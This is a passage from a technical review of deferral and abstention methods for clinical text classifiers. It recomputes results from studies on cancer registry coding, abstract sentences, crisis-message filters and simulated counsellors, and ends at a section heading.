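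Suppose that 70% of notes like this one describe a reaction, and that the reviewer labels 90% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.37 for a reaction, 0.16 for no reaction and 0.47 for "defer", which are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 divided by their sum. The output for "defer" is the largest, so the system defers. In general, the system defers when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the most probable label is, which is the ideal rule when review carries no penalty. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing the surrogate loss leads to this rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

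Joint training should help most when the classifier is too simple to learn everything, because training can then focus it on the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with a reviewer who was as accurate as possible on one of them. Jointly training a linear model raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training separate models of the label and the reviewer, then using whichever of the classifier or reviewer looked more reliable. This gain required an adjusted loss that ignored the true label wherever the reviewer was right; with the unadjusted loss, joint training only matched the separate models.

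Joint training also showed little benefit in their one test on text, which sorted 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated reviewer was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. Joint training was 92.9% accurate and separate models were 92.4% accurate, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

The separate models also widened the gap in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets when the simulated reviewer was equally accurate on both. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, with the higher rate on tweets in African-American English. The reviewer's gap was only 0.03, but the combined system's was 0.449. A clinic therefore can't assume that adding a fair reviewer makes its system fairer.

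### What the training data must contain

Training a policy to defer requires the true label and the reviewer's own decision for each case, and hospitals rarely have both. If the reviewer's decision is also recorded as the true label, the reviewer always appears to be right, and the policy learns to defer as if reviewers made no mistakes. To collect both, a team would need to have ordinary reviewers label a sample under normal working conditions, then have a panel decide the correct labels.

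Human decisions are needed for only part of the training set. Mozannar and Sontag used human decisions on 5,000 photographs to train a model that predicts when people mislabel them, then filled in the missing decisions for another 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate models and 95.2% for people alone. However, it sent 48% of the images to a person, while the separate models sent 21%. The loss in this experiment included no penalty for review, so training did not discourage unnecessary deferrals. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed penalty for each consultation, which would discourage deferrals that bring little benefit.

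*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) reduces the labelling further by choosing which cases to show the expert during training. This would suit a hospital where pharmacists' time costs more than computing. However, new reviewers may make different mistakes, so the hospital would have to repeat some of the labelling when staff change.

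### Adding a deferral rule to a fixed classifier

Two-stage methods train only the deferral rule and leave the classifier unchanged. This suits a hospital that bought its classifier or doesn't want to repeat the validation that retraining would require. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops surrogate losses for two-stage methods, including when the rule must choose between several experts.

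Jitkrittum and colleagues use a simpler method. For each validation case, the training target is 1 if only the second decision-maker is right, −1 if only the first model is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. A small network learns to predict this target from the first model's probabilities, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds the cost of review. Notes too unclear for either to classify correctly have a target of 0, so the system learns not to send them for review.

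The test used photographs and a second classifier trained mostly on dogs. The learned rule sent dog images to the second classifier, while a confidence gate also sent it other doubtful images, which it classified poorly. When the second classifier was good at everything, the learned rule had little or no advantage. The learned rule can also overfit. In one test, a network with only two small hidden layers did well on its training data but poorly on new images. Reviewers' decisions are expensive to collect, so a clinic would probably have far fewer examples and face a greater risk of overfitting.

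The best medical evidence for modelling both the model's errors and the doctors' comes from photographs of the retina. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained one network to predict a diagnostic model's errors and another to predict doctors' errors, then ranked images by the difference between the two predictions. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the model about 4%, while the best division of the images between them gave about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from using the time doctors saved to get several opinions on the images they still read.

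Ranking by the model's uncertainty alone also beat doctors and full automation, but by less. It identified 35% of the images as a group on which the model made no errors, compared with 44% for the two error predictors. The second network learned from disagreement between doctors, so it needs no settled diagnosis, but it would miss cases where doctors agree on a wrong answer.

### Sentences from trial abstracts

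In *Learning Selective Deferral Policies for Reliable Medical Text Classification*, Albalawi and Alzahrani (2026) tested a two-stage deferral policy. Their classifier, PubMedBERT, assigned each sentence in the abstracts of randomised trials to one of five roles: background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. It classified 88.9% of the 29,493 test sentences correctly. In many of its errors, it confused background with objective, or results with conclusions.

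The policy estimates the probability that PubMedBERT is wrong, using many decision trees trained on validation sentences. Its 19 features include confidence, entropy, margin, calibrated confidence, measures from 15 dropout passes and the predicted role. The final risk score blends the estimated probability of error with 1 minus the calibrated confidence. The system ranks all sentences by this score and defers the top 5%, 10% or 20%.

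Without deferral, the system error was 0.1108. The table compares the learned policy with a gate that defers the sentences with the lowest calibrated confidence. It then shows the learned policy's system error with simulated reviewers of different accuracy.

| Deferred | Selective risk, gate | Selective risk, learned | System error, perfect reviewer | System error, 95% accurate | System error, 90% accurate |
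|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0900 | 0.0889 | 0.0845 | 0.0870 | 0.0895 |
| 10% | 0.0730 | 0.0719 | 0.0647 | 0.0697 | 0.0747 |
| 20% | 0.0467 | 0.0450 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 | 0.0560 |

Learning the policy accounts for little of the fall from 0.1108 to 0.0360. With a perfect reviewer, the confidence gate would have reached about 0.0374 at the same budget, or 98% of the improvement. The learned policy left about 43 fewer errors than the gate among the roughly 23,600 sentences it kept. The difference was statistically significant only at the 20% budget, and Albalawi and Alzahrani describe the gains as modest.

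The dropout features account for most of the small gain. A version of the policy with only confidence, entropy and margin had a system error of 0.0373, almost the same as the gate. Shuffling the dropout features in the finished policy overstates their importance. It raised system error by 0.033 on average, but a policy trained without them, using the simple and calibrated scores, reached 0.0371, only 0.001 worse than the full version. The 15 dropout passes took about seven minutes for the whole test set on a fast processor, so the added time would matter little for an overnight batch.

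Albalawi and Alzahrani also list a risk of 0.036 for another classifier, BioBERT, against 0.045 for PubMedBERT. This comparison may mix two measures, because 0.045 is PubMedBERT's selective risk and 0.036 is almost identical to PubMedBERT's system error.

The study used simulated reviewers with the same error rate on every sentence. A confidence gate can already be ideal under that condition, so the experiment couldn't show whether a policy that models the reviewer would do better. Real reviewers would probably make more errors on the deferred sentences, since background and objective sentences can be hard to tell apart. PubMedBERT was wrong about 37% of the sentences deferred at the 20% budget. If reviewers were wrong about 25% of them, system error would be 0.086, and two thirds of the improvement would disappear.

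The texts are also edited research abstracts, which are tidier than clinical notes and have labels that are less rare. Putting a sentence in the wrong section doesn't harm a patient either. For a clinic, the practical lesson is to try a calibrated confidence gate first, then measure how often its own reviewers are right about the cases the gate selects. A trained policy is worth the extra effort only if the reviewers' errors vary in a way the policy can predict.

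### Deferring to a language model

*L2D-Clinical* replaces the human reviewer with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model. One task, scored by F1, was to find sentences about adverse drug events in published case reports. The other, scored by macro-F1, was to decide from hospital discharge summaries whether a treatment had helped, harmed or done neither.

| System | Drug events (500 sentences) | Treatment outcomes (279 cases) |
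|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| Confidence gate | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| Learned deferral | 0.928 | 0.980 |

The drug-event result is more surprising because the system improved by deferring 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano, which was much worse than BERT overall. GPT-5-nano missed only 5% of the drug events, compared with 12% for BERT, but raised many more false alarms. A reviewer who is less accurate than the classifier on average could likewise help if the system defers the right cases.

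The gains are small in absolute terms. The reported accuracies imply that BERT misclassified 26 sentences, the gate 23 and learned deferral 21. The paper's error analysis, however, counts 36 remaining errors, which is inconsistent with its reported accuracy of 95.8%. For treatment outcomes, the headline gain of 9.3 points is over BERT. The gain over using GPT-5-nano for every case is 1.3 points, or about five cases, although the combined system used GPT-5-nano for only 16.8% of cases.

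The policy's training target records only whether BERT was wrong, although the paper describes the policy as deferring when BERT will probably fail and the language model, GPT-5-nano, is probably right. GPT-5-nano's accuracy affects deferral only through the single threshold, which the team tuned for the F1 of the combined system. The policy therefore cannot directly learn that a sentence is hard for both models. Both were wrong on 19 of the 36 errors counted in the paper.

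The outcome labelling is another weakness. Two larger language models labelled each case, and the team discarded the 16% of cases on which the models disagreed. A human expert checked 139 of the remaining labels and agreed with all of them, so those labels are probably accurate. But the discarded cases are likely to include many of the ambiguous ones that a deferral policy is meant to handle.

The results apply only partly to deferral to clinicians. A team can run a language model on every validation case and record where it is right, so training the deferral policy on the difference between the two models would have been easy. Collecting the same record from clinicians takes their time, and their accuracy may vary with fatigue and workload.

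### Predicting which answers users reject

Feedback from daily use seems like an easy substitute for that record. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* tested it on a language model that answers staff questions inside the patient record system of an academic medical centre. Users could click thumbs up or down after each answer, and did so for 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Cleaning the data left 878 rated questions, a third of them with rejected answers.

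Before a language model wrote its answer, a logistic regression predicted whether the answer would be rejected. Its inputs were a numerical representation of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. The team retrained it every week during a 19-week test. ROC-AUC was 0.719, with a 95% interval from 0.670 to 0.767, and macro-F1 was 0.591 at a cut-off tuned on earlier data.

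The test period contained 168 rejections among 427 rated answers. These are the results at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Flagged | Rejections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.365 | 263 | 138 | 125 |
| 0.102 | 415 | 167 | 248 |

At the highest cut-off, 88% of the answers the system withheld would be ones that users rejected, but it would catch only 13% of all rejected answers. The paper suggests using the lowest cut-off to trigger extra checks, because it catches 99% of them. That cut-off also flags all but 12 of the 427 questions, so checking every answer would take little extra work. A ranking of this quality can identify a few answers that users are very likely to dislike, but it can't identify which of the others are safe to leave unchecked.

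The text of the question added very little. ROC-AUC was 0.715 without the text and 0.618 with the text alone. Most of the signal came from who was asking, where they worked and which language model answered. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some physicians complained of false information or missing details, but the two groups also asked different questions and may have had different standards.

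Rejections are an imperfect measure of error, because a user can reject a correct answer for being too vague or accept a wrong one without noticing. If a hospital used predicted rejections to decide which questions should go to a person, it would tend to send questions from the staff who reject answers most often and leave the others with the model's answers. An error that a nurse practitioner had no reason to suspect would appear as a success in the training data, and the policy would learn not to defer similar cases.

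## Results of abstention on clinical notes, reports and messages

Most tests of abstention on clinical text report accuracy only on the accepted cases. Hardly any measure the reviewer's errors, but readers can often use the published figures to work out the model's errors on withheld cases.

### Veterinary notes

Vets' notes rarely carry diagnosis codes, partly because few insurers ask for them. In *DeepTag*, Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to add 42 broad codes, using 112,558 notes that experts at Colorado State University had labelled. On 5,628 other notes from the same hospital, the network had an average F1 of 0.82, weighted by how common each code was, and got every code right on 48% of them.

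The team tested two rules for choosing whole notes to withhold. The first used the network's confidence in each code. The second used another model, trained to predict the accuracy of a note's codes from the 42 confidence scores. F1 rose under both rules as the team withheld more notes, up to 90%, and it rose faster under the learned rule. The paper shows these results only as curves. Some other learned rules did no better than the confidence rule, and nobody reviewed the withheld notes.

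Performance was much worse on 586 notes from a private practice in California, where F1 was 0.63 and the network got every code right on only 17% of them. About 15% of the words in those notes did not appear in the Colorado notes. Precision for tumours fell from 92% to 26%, probably in part because Colorado State is a cancer referral centre and the network had learned to predict tumours often.

### Cancer registry reports

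The largest body of work concerns pathology reports in the US National Cancer Institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results (SEER) program, which collects records from cancer registries. The program requires accuracy above 97% before registries can use software to code reports automatically. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, explain that if the software is not accurate enough, a registrar has to check all its labels, which removes much of the saving from automation.

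Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020), in *Why I'm not Answering*, tried to reach a target of 95% by giving a neural network an extra label, "abstain", for each of six tasks. During training, the network is penalized when it uses this label. A lower penalty makes it abstain more, so the team could adjust the penalty to trade coverage for accuracy.

An ordinary version of the network identified the cancer's primary site correctly in 92.0% of test reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. The abstaining version withheld 24.5% of the reports and was 98.8% accurate on the rest. But the ordinary network was just as accurate on the reports that the abstaining version kept, and the two versions never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points on any task. The gain from training with an abstain label therefore came from selecting reports to withhold rather than from better labels. The ordinary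 network would have labelled about 71% of the withheld reports correctly.

Many withheld reports described cancer that had spread. Words beginning with "metast" appeared in 65% of a sample of withheld lung cancer reports, compared with 40% of correctly classified ones. Registries code the place where a cancer started, which is hard to identify from a report on tissue taken from elsewhere in the body. The network also withheld a larger share of reports from Utah and New Jersey, whose data it had not seen in training. For histology (the type of cancer cell), it withheld 47% of reports from those states, compared with 39% from Louisiana and Kentucky. Accuracy on the accepted reports still fell from 90.3% to 87.9%, so the extra abstention only partly offset the effect of the new data.

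Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, trained and tested a later version that had to meet the 97% target on every task, using 1.04 million reports. The first column of accuracies comes from a version that could not abstain.

| Task | Possible labels | Accuracy, all reports | Withheld | Accuracy, accepted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
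| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 17.5% | 97.6% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 72.0% | 97.5% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 78.5% | 97.5% |
| Laterality (side of the body) | 7 | 91.7% | 21.5% | 97.6% |
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 4 | 98.0% | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| All five | | 52.2% | 87.3% | 97.5% |

Meeting the target for histology required a lot of human review. If the version without abstention was again about as accurate as the abstaining version on the accepted reports, it would have labelled about 73% of the withheld ones correctly. Registrars would then read nearly three correctly labelled reports for every error they could fix.

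The model also failed completely on some rarer cancers, which the 97% figure does not show. It never assigned the label "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma", a type of breast cancer. According to the paper's results, the model abstained on 94.1% of reports in this class and mislabeled the other 5.9%, although the paper describes it as abstaining on the entire class. Ductal carcinoma was about 20 times as common, so these errors barely affected the average.

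Even a registrar could not code some of the withheld reports from the text alone. Under SEER's rules for lung cancer, the histology code sometimes depends on what a physician confirmed later or how the patient was treated, and the pathology report may not include this information. Registrars had also based some of the reference labels on several documents, while the model read one report at a time. Human review of such reports helps only if the reviewer can see the rest of the patient's record.

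Classifiers may not need an abstain label. Peluso and colleagues paired ordinary networks with four confidence scores and tested them on reports from seven registries. With each score, the networks reached the required accuracy while withholding fewer reports than the abstaining classifier. A team can also change the accuracy target by moving a cut-off, without the retraining that the abstaining classifier needs. Results were less clear on reports unlike the training data, although the networks with the best score still withheld fewer reports than the abstaining classifier.

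*Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* used a neural network with abstention to identify patients whose cancer had spread. The network had a recall of 0.894 on SEER reports, compared with 0.824 for a general-purpose language model. Recall rose when the network kept only the 72.9% of reports with the lowest uncertainty. However, recall among accepted reports doesn't count the metastases in withheld ones, so it can rise simply because the network withheld the difficult positives.

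### Automatic coding in the registries

SEER registries now use abstention in routine work, with staff reading the withheld reports. According to the software manual, SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), the system first determines whether a report concerns a cancer that the registry must record. If so, a second program tries to code it. The program codes the report automatically when it predicts all the fields at its highest confidence level, where accuracy is above 97% for each field and for all of them together. When confidence is slightly lower but every field still passes its own check, the program codes most of the reports and sends a random sample to staff for quality control. It sends the rest to staff for manual coding, along with reports that have certain combinations of site and histology that registries always want a person to see.

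For each field in a withheld report, staff see up to three suggested codes, each with a score. The manual warns that the scores are not probabilities and that all the suggestions may be wrong. Most reports that the first program classifies as not reportable skip this step. The registry uses them to update existing patients' records, and they then leave the workflow, so a registrar may never see a report that was wrongly classified as not reportable.

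The trade magazine For The Record reported in 2023 that 12 registries, which handle more than four million reports a year, had adopted the coding software. It coded 23% to 27% of reports with over 98% accuracy and saved about 14,000 hours of work. The magazine gives 55 seconds as the software's time per report, but the estimate of hours saved is consistent with that figure only if it is a registrar's time per report. Slides by Hanson and Hsu also give a range of 23% to 27%, and Hanson (2024) later put the share at about 32%. These shares are well above the 12.7% of reports that received all five labels in the 2025 test, perhaps because the registries use newer models or better confidence scores.

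Automation is easier to accept here because a wrong code distorts the statistics but normally doesn't change anyone's treatment. *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, classes the software as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting.

### Research records at Stanford

In 2023, a Stanford team used abstention when extracting research data from patients' records. For one task, a logistic regression based on words and short phrases classified pathology reports by whether the patient had a new diagnosis of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The classifier had two cut-offs, and reports that scored between them went to review.

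The team set the costs by asking clinicians and abstractors how many charts they would read to avoid one error. Excluding one outlier, the answers averaged 13.5 charts for a false positive and 8 for a false negative. If the probabilities were calibrated, Chow's rule would send everything with a probability between 0.125 and 0.93 to a person. The team instead searched for the pair of cut-offs with the lowest total cost.

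The glioblastoma classifier abstained on 43% of reports. Compared with a version with one cut-off and no abstention, specificity rose from 0.79 to 0.96 and recall from 0.94 to 0.96. The published figures imply that about two thirds of the reports were positive, and that the error rate fell from about 11% with one cut-off to about 4% among accepted reports. Three classifiers for rectal cancer and its surgery abstained on only 5% to 10% of reports. For one operation, recall rose from 0.71 with a single cut-off to 0.91 among accepted reports.

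The results for depression depended almost entirely on the penalties assigned to errors and abstentions. As the team varied these penalties, the classifiers abstained on between 0% and 97% of notes, and the total penalty ranged from 58% lower to 9% higher than that of a classifier that always answered. Setting a classifier's two cut-offs equal prevents it from abstaining, so the increases probably mean that some cut-offs suited the tuning data better than the test data.

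Human abstractors handled the withheld charts, and the study treats their labels as the truth. However, when the team examined the classifier's apparent errors during development, it found that some were the abstractors' mistakes and corrected those labels.

### Guided deferral for spinal MRI reports

Most systems pass a withheld case to a reviewer with little or no explanation. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) adds written guidance. Its language model reads a lower-back MRI report and decides whether a given type of narrowing is present at a given level of the spine. It writes the best reason for a positive answer, the best reason against, and a probability. A small classifier estimates a second probability from the language model's internal state. The system defers the cases whose probability is closest to 0.5.

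The data came from only 100 reports, but labeling three types of narrowing at six levels produced 1,800 yes-or-no labels, about 95% of them negative. On 540 test labels, averaging the two probabilities gave an F1 of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 before any deferral. These figures appear to be averages of the scores for positive and negative labels, since another row in the results would otherwise be impossible. If so, recall for actual narrowing was nearer 0.82. Average accuracy over all rates of deferral was 0.997, but a program that always answered "no" would score about 0.95.

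Imbalance also affects the usual measure of calibration. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bands by probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each band, and weights each gap by the share of cases in that band. With rare positives, almost all the weight falls on the lowest band. Strong and colleagues therefore mix in equal weights:

weight of a band = (1 − γ) × share of cases in the band + γ / number of bands.

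The study uses ten bands and sets γ to 0.3. Suppose that 91% of cases fall in the lowest band, where the gap is 0.01, and 1% fall in each of the other nine, where the gap is 0.20. The ordinary error is 0.027, which looks excellent, but the adjusted error is 0.073 because each sparse band has a weight of 0.037 instead of 0.01.

The adjustment was useful for comparing the probabilities that three models output as text. Ordinary calibration error was nearly the same for all three (0.26 or 0.27), but the adjusted measure ranked them in the same order as their performance under deferral. The adjusted measure is noisy, though, because in a test of 540 labels a band with 1% of the cases holds about five.

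In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them a spine specialist, judged the 30 most uncertain test cases. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its guidance and could change their answer. Every participant's accuracy improved, and on average their final answers were more accurate than the model's. They were more likely to change their minds when the model was right than when it was wrong. Participants got no guidance when they made the same mistake as the model, and the study didn't separate the effect of the written reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed.

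### Orthopaedic notes in three languages

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, sorted notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal or hip problems. Their system accepts a label only if the model's confidence is at least 0.60, the note mentions symptoms that a physician-reviewed list links to the category, and the text shows no sign of language problems, such as an unexpected mixture of scripts.

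On 5,000 test notes, the model was 71.5% accurate without abstention. With abstention, the system accepted 72.3% of the notes and was 84.4% accurate on those. It accepted a smaller share of Punjabi notes than English notes (70% against 75%), but the accuracy gap between the languages narrowed from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

No clinician reviewed the withheld notes. The paper's estimate assumes that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors they receive. Of the 1,425 errors, 564 were in accepted notes and 861 in withheld ones, so reviewers would correct about 603 and 822 would remain. The error rate over all notes would fall from 28.5% to 16.4%. This assumes that reviewers leave the 524 correct withheld labels unchanged. If they wrongly changed a tenth of those, the error rate would be 17.5%. Review would probably help here even if the reviewers were mediocre, because the model was wrong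 on 62% of the withheld notes.

The starting accuracy is hard to explain. The same model was 87.9% accurate on the full test set, from which Ali and colleagues say they drew the 5,000 notes at random. Chance would normally change accuracy in a sample of that size by less than one percentage point, but the difference here was 16 points. If the reported figures are right, the system was less accurate on the notes it accepted than the model was on the whole test set without abstention. Two of the comparison models also have ROC-AUCs below 0.5 on balanced data, although one of them sorted about 60% of notes correctly into six categories. That suggests a mistake in calculating the ROC-AUCs, and the study's other figures deserve some caution too.

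The results don't show which of the three checks helped. A rule based on confidence alone reached 80.2% accuracy at 75.0% coverage, but the team configured each rule separately, so the difference between this rule and the three-check rule doesn't isolate the effect of adding the other two checks.

### Crisis messages

Systems that look for crisis messages usually defer only flagged messages to a human reviewer and let the others through.

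Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health technology company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, it missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms. Sensitivity (recall) was 0.990, specificity was 0.992, and 99% of its flags were correct.

Real crises are much rarer. If 100 of 10,000 messages are crises, the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.8% of the other 9,900, which is about 79 messages. The share of flags that are true is then

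99 / (99 + 79) = 56%.

At the 0.55% prevalence in Cerebral's messages, 41% of flags would be true. The estimate is also uncertain because it depends on only seven false alarms. The 95% interval for specificity runs from 0.984 to 0.996, so at 1% prevalence the share of true flags could be from 38% to 71%.

A precision of 56% would still be very good if a person reviewed the flags, since they would read 178 messages to find 99 crises. It would be much less acceptable if each flag automatically sent the police to someone's home. Nelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own projection at 2% prevalence and recommend human review of the alerts.

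Specificity may be lower in real use. The simulated non-crisis messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. Few messages resembled the difficult ones that a real clinic receives, such as a patient describing a suicide attempt from years ago. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels, which also suggests that the messages were easy to classify. On a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, also checked by clinicians, specificity fell to 0.859. The table applies the results from both sets to 10,000 messages, 100 of them crises, and includes two general-purpose filters from the same study.

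| Filter | Test messages | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Simulated | 99 | 79 | 56% |
| Verily | Second set | 98 | 1,396 | 7% |
| OpenAI | Simulated | 42 | 10 | 81% |
| OpenAI | Second set | 88 | 1,000 | 8% |
| NVIDIA | Simulated | 76 | 2,416 | 3% |
| NVIDIA | Second set | 91 | 1,129 | 7% |

OpenAI's filter has the highest precision on the simulated messages, but it misses 58 of the 100 crises. On the second set, none of the three has precision above 8%. That set may be as unrepresentative as the first, since all its messages came from a collection about suicide and self-harm. A clinic should therefore expect precision between the two. Cerebral's live system did better than that, since its precision of about two thirds implies a specificity of about 99.7% over all messages.

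Posts written by people in distress are harder to label. For *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) collected 600 Reddit posts, which mental health professionals labelled for seven kinds of crisis, including self-harm, domestic violence and active or passive suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1 of 15 language models, at 0.816. Verily's filter scored 0.939, but for its own crisis types and on simulated messages it had already flagged as crises. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5. The benchmark scores may be slightly too high, because an expert rechecked the human labels only where they differed from the answers of GPT-5 and Claude.

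GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical labels for 68.5% of the posts. A clinic could accept those labels and send the other 31.5% to a person, but the study didn't test this rule, and the models can all give the same wrong label. Gemini also returned nothing for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. This was unplanned abstention, and the posts a filter blocks may well be among the most serious, so a system built on such a model needs to send blocked messages for urgent review.

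### Error rates over all cases

The table below converts the results into error rates. The fifth column gives the model's error rate on the withheld cases. Review reduces errors only if reviewers get a smaller share of those cases wrong. The sixth column uses a reviewer error rate of 10% on the withheld cases, which is only illustrative because none of these studies measured it.

| Study | Accepted | Error, all cases | Error, accepted | Error, withheld | System error with 10% reviewer error | Did people review withheld cases? |
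|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, veterinary notes | 10–100% | – | – | – | – | No |
| Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2020), cancer site | 75.5% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 29% | 3.4% | No |
| Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2025), histology | 21.5% | 21.4% | 2.6% | about 27% | 8.4% | No |
| SEER, registries in use | 23–32% | – | below 3% | – | – | Yes, as routine work |
| Stanford, glioblastoma | 57% | about 11% | about 4% | about 21% | about 7% | Yes, but their labels count as the truth |
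| Strong and colleagues, MRI reports | 94% | – | – | – | – | Yes, 20 non-specialists |
| Ali and colleagues, orthopaedic notes | 72.3% | 28.5% | 15.6% | 62% | 14.1% | No, hypothetical only |

In the four studies with complete figures, the drop from the third column to the fourth comes mainly from removing hard cases. The 2020 registry study shows this directly, because the ordinary network was equally accurate on the accepted reports. The sixth column estimates what would remain after review. Some of the improvement usually persists, but as with the PubMed sentences, it comes from the reviewer's answers, not from better labels by the model.

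If registrars were wrong 10% of the time, they would cause 7.9 of the 8.4 percentage points of remaining error for histology. The 97% target would then be too strict, since the model would withhold many reports that it was more likely than the registrars to label correctly. If registrars were wrong only 2% of the time, the remaining error would be about 2.1% and the target would be easier to defend. Judging SEER's target for the software therefore requires measuring the registrars' accuracy too.

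Other gains came from better decisions over all cases. *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment*, one of the registry studies, trained a single network to imitate the combined predictions of 1,000 others, which made it more accurate and reduced the number of reports it withheld. Strong and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on answers from a larger one, and F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.94 with no cases deferred. In the Reddit study, a majority vote among the three models got every label right on 84.5% of posts, compared with 82.2% for the best single model. The guidance in the MRI pilot also improved decisions, but these were the ones people made on the withheld cases.

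## What happens when clinicians receive the deferred cases

Hardly any study of abstention on clinical text measures how often reviewers get the deferred cases wrong. The error rate of the whole system depends on that figure as well as on the model:

system error = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × reviewer's error rate on deferred cases,

where the deferral rate is 1 minus coverage. A hospital that has measured its reviewers at all has probably done so on a sample of ordinary cases, and deferred cases tend to be harder.

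### When the reviewer's average is the wrong figure

In a hypothetical example, a classifier and a reviewer both label the same 1,000 notes, and the classifier would defer the 200 with its lowest confidence scores.

| | Notes | Classifier's errors | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 40 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| Deferred | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

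The reviewer's error rate on the deferred notes is 15%, so the true system error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. If the hospital uses the reviewer's average error rate instead, it expects a system error of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5%. The reviewer reaches the same 5% by reading everything, so deferral would seem to save four fifths of the reading without adding errors. With deferral, the hospital actually has 70 errors instead of 50, though that is still fewer than with the classifier alone.

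All 20 extra errors are in the accepted notes, where the classifier makes 40 errors and the reviewer would have made 20. The reviewer gets 30 of the deferred notes wrong under either arrangement. A hospital whose staff already read every note should therefore compare selective risk with the staff's error rate on the accepted notes, which is usually lower than their overall error rate because these notes are easier.

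The formula also assumes that deferring a case doesn't change the reviewer's answer. If being told that the model was unsure raised the reviewer's error rate on the deferred notes from 15% to 20%, system error would be 8%.

### Simulated child abuse counsellors

Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, varied the reviewer's accuracy in a simulation. They trained a small language model to read Korean counselling sessions with children and decide whether each child had suffered neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse. A session counts as correct only if all four labels are right. If the model is too unsure of any label, the whole session goes to a counsellor.

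The model labelled 291 of 321 test sessions correctly. For the deferred sessions, the team assumed counsellors who were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and no real counsellor reviewed them. The second column below follows from the results for perfect counsellors, and the last three columns give the share of all sessions labelled correctly.

| Sessions deferred | Model's errors among them | 100% accurate | 90% accurate | 80% accurate |
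|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 20 (6%) | 8 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| 81 (25%) | 18 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.928 |
| 120 (37%) | 26 | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.913 |
| 165 (51%) | 28 | 0.994 | 0.942 | 0.891 |
| 321 (100%) | 30 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

Deferring more sessions never lowers accuracy if the counsellors are perfect, but if they are right 80% of the time, accuracy peaks and then falls. Once half the sessions go to review, it is lower than with no review. The model was right on 137 of the 165 sessions in that half, or 83%, so these counsellors do slightly worse than the model. Review does help on the first 20 sessions deferred, where the model got 8 wrong and even the weakest counsellors would get only about 4 wrong.

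The published figures for 81 deferred sessions are too high for the stated counsellor accuracies of 90% and 80%, because they imply accuracies of 96% and 86%. At the stated accuracies, the results would be about 0.937 and 0.912, and the best policy in the table for the weakest counsellors would be to defer only the first 20 sessions.

Real counsellors might need an even lower deferral rate. In the simulation, they are equally accurate on every session, but the model's confidence is probably lowest in sessions where children hint at abuse without describing it, which are hard for people too. The measure also gives equal weight to a missed case of sexual abuse and an unfounded suspicion of neglect.

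The choice of model also affects how many sessions can be deferred. A second model had almost the same accuracy without deferral (0.903), but it assigned full confidence to so many predictions that no limit short of full review could defer more than 21% of sessions. Nine of its errors were among the sessions it never deferred.

### Clinicians who knew the model had deferred

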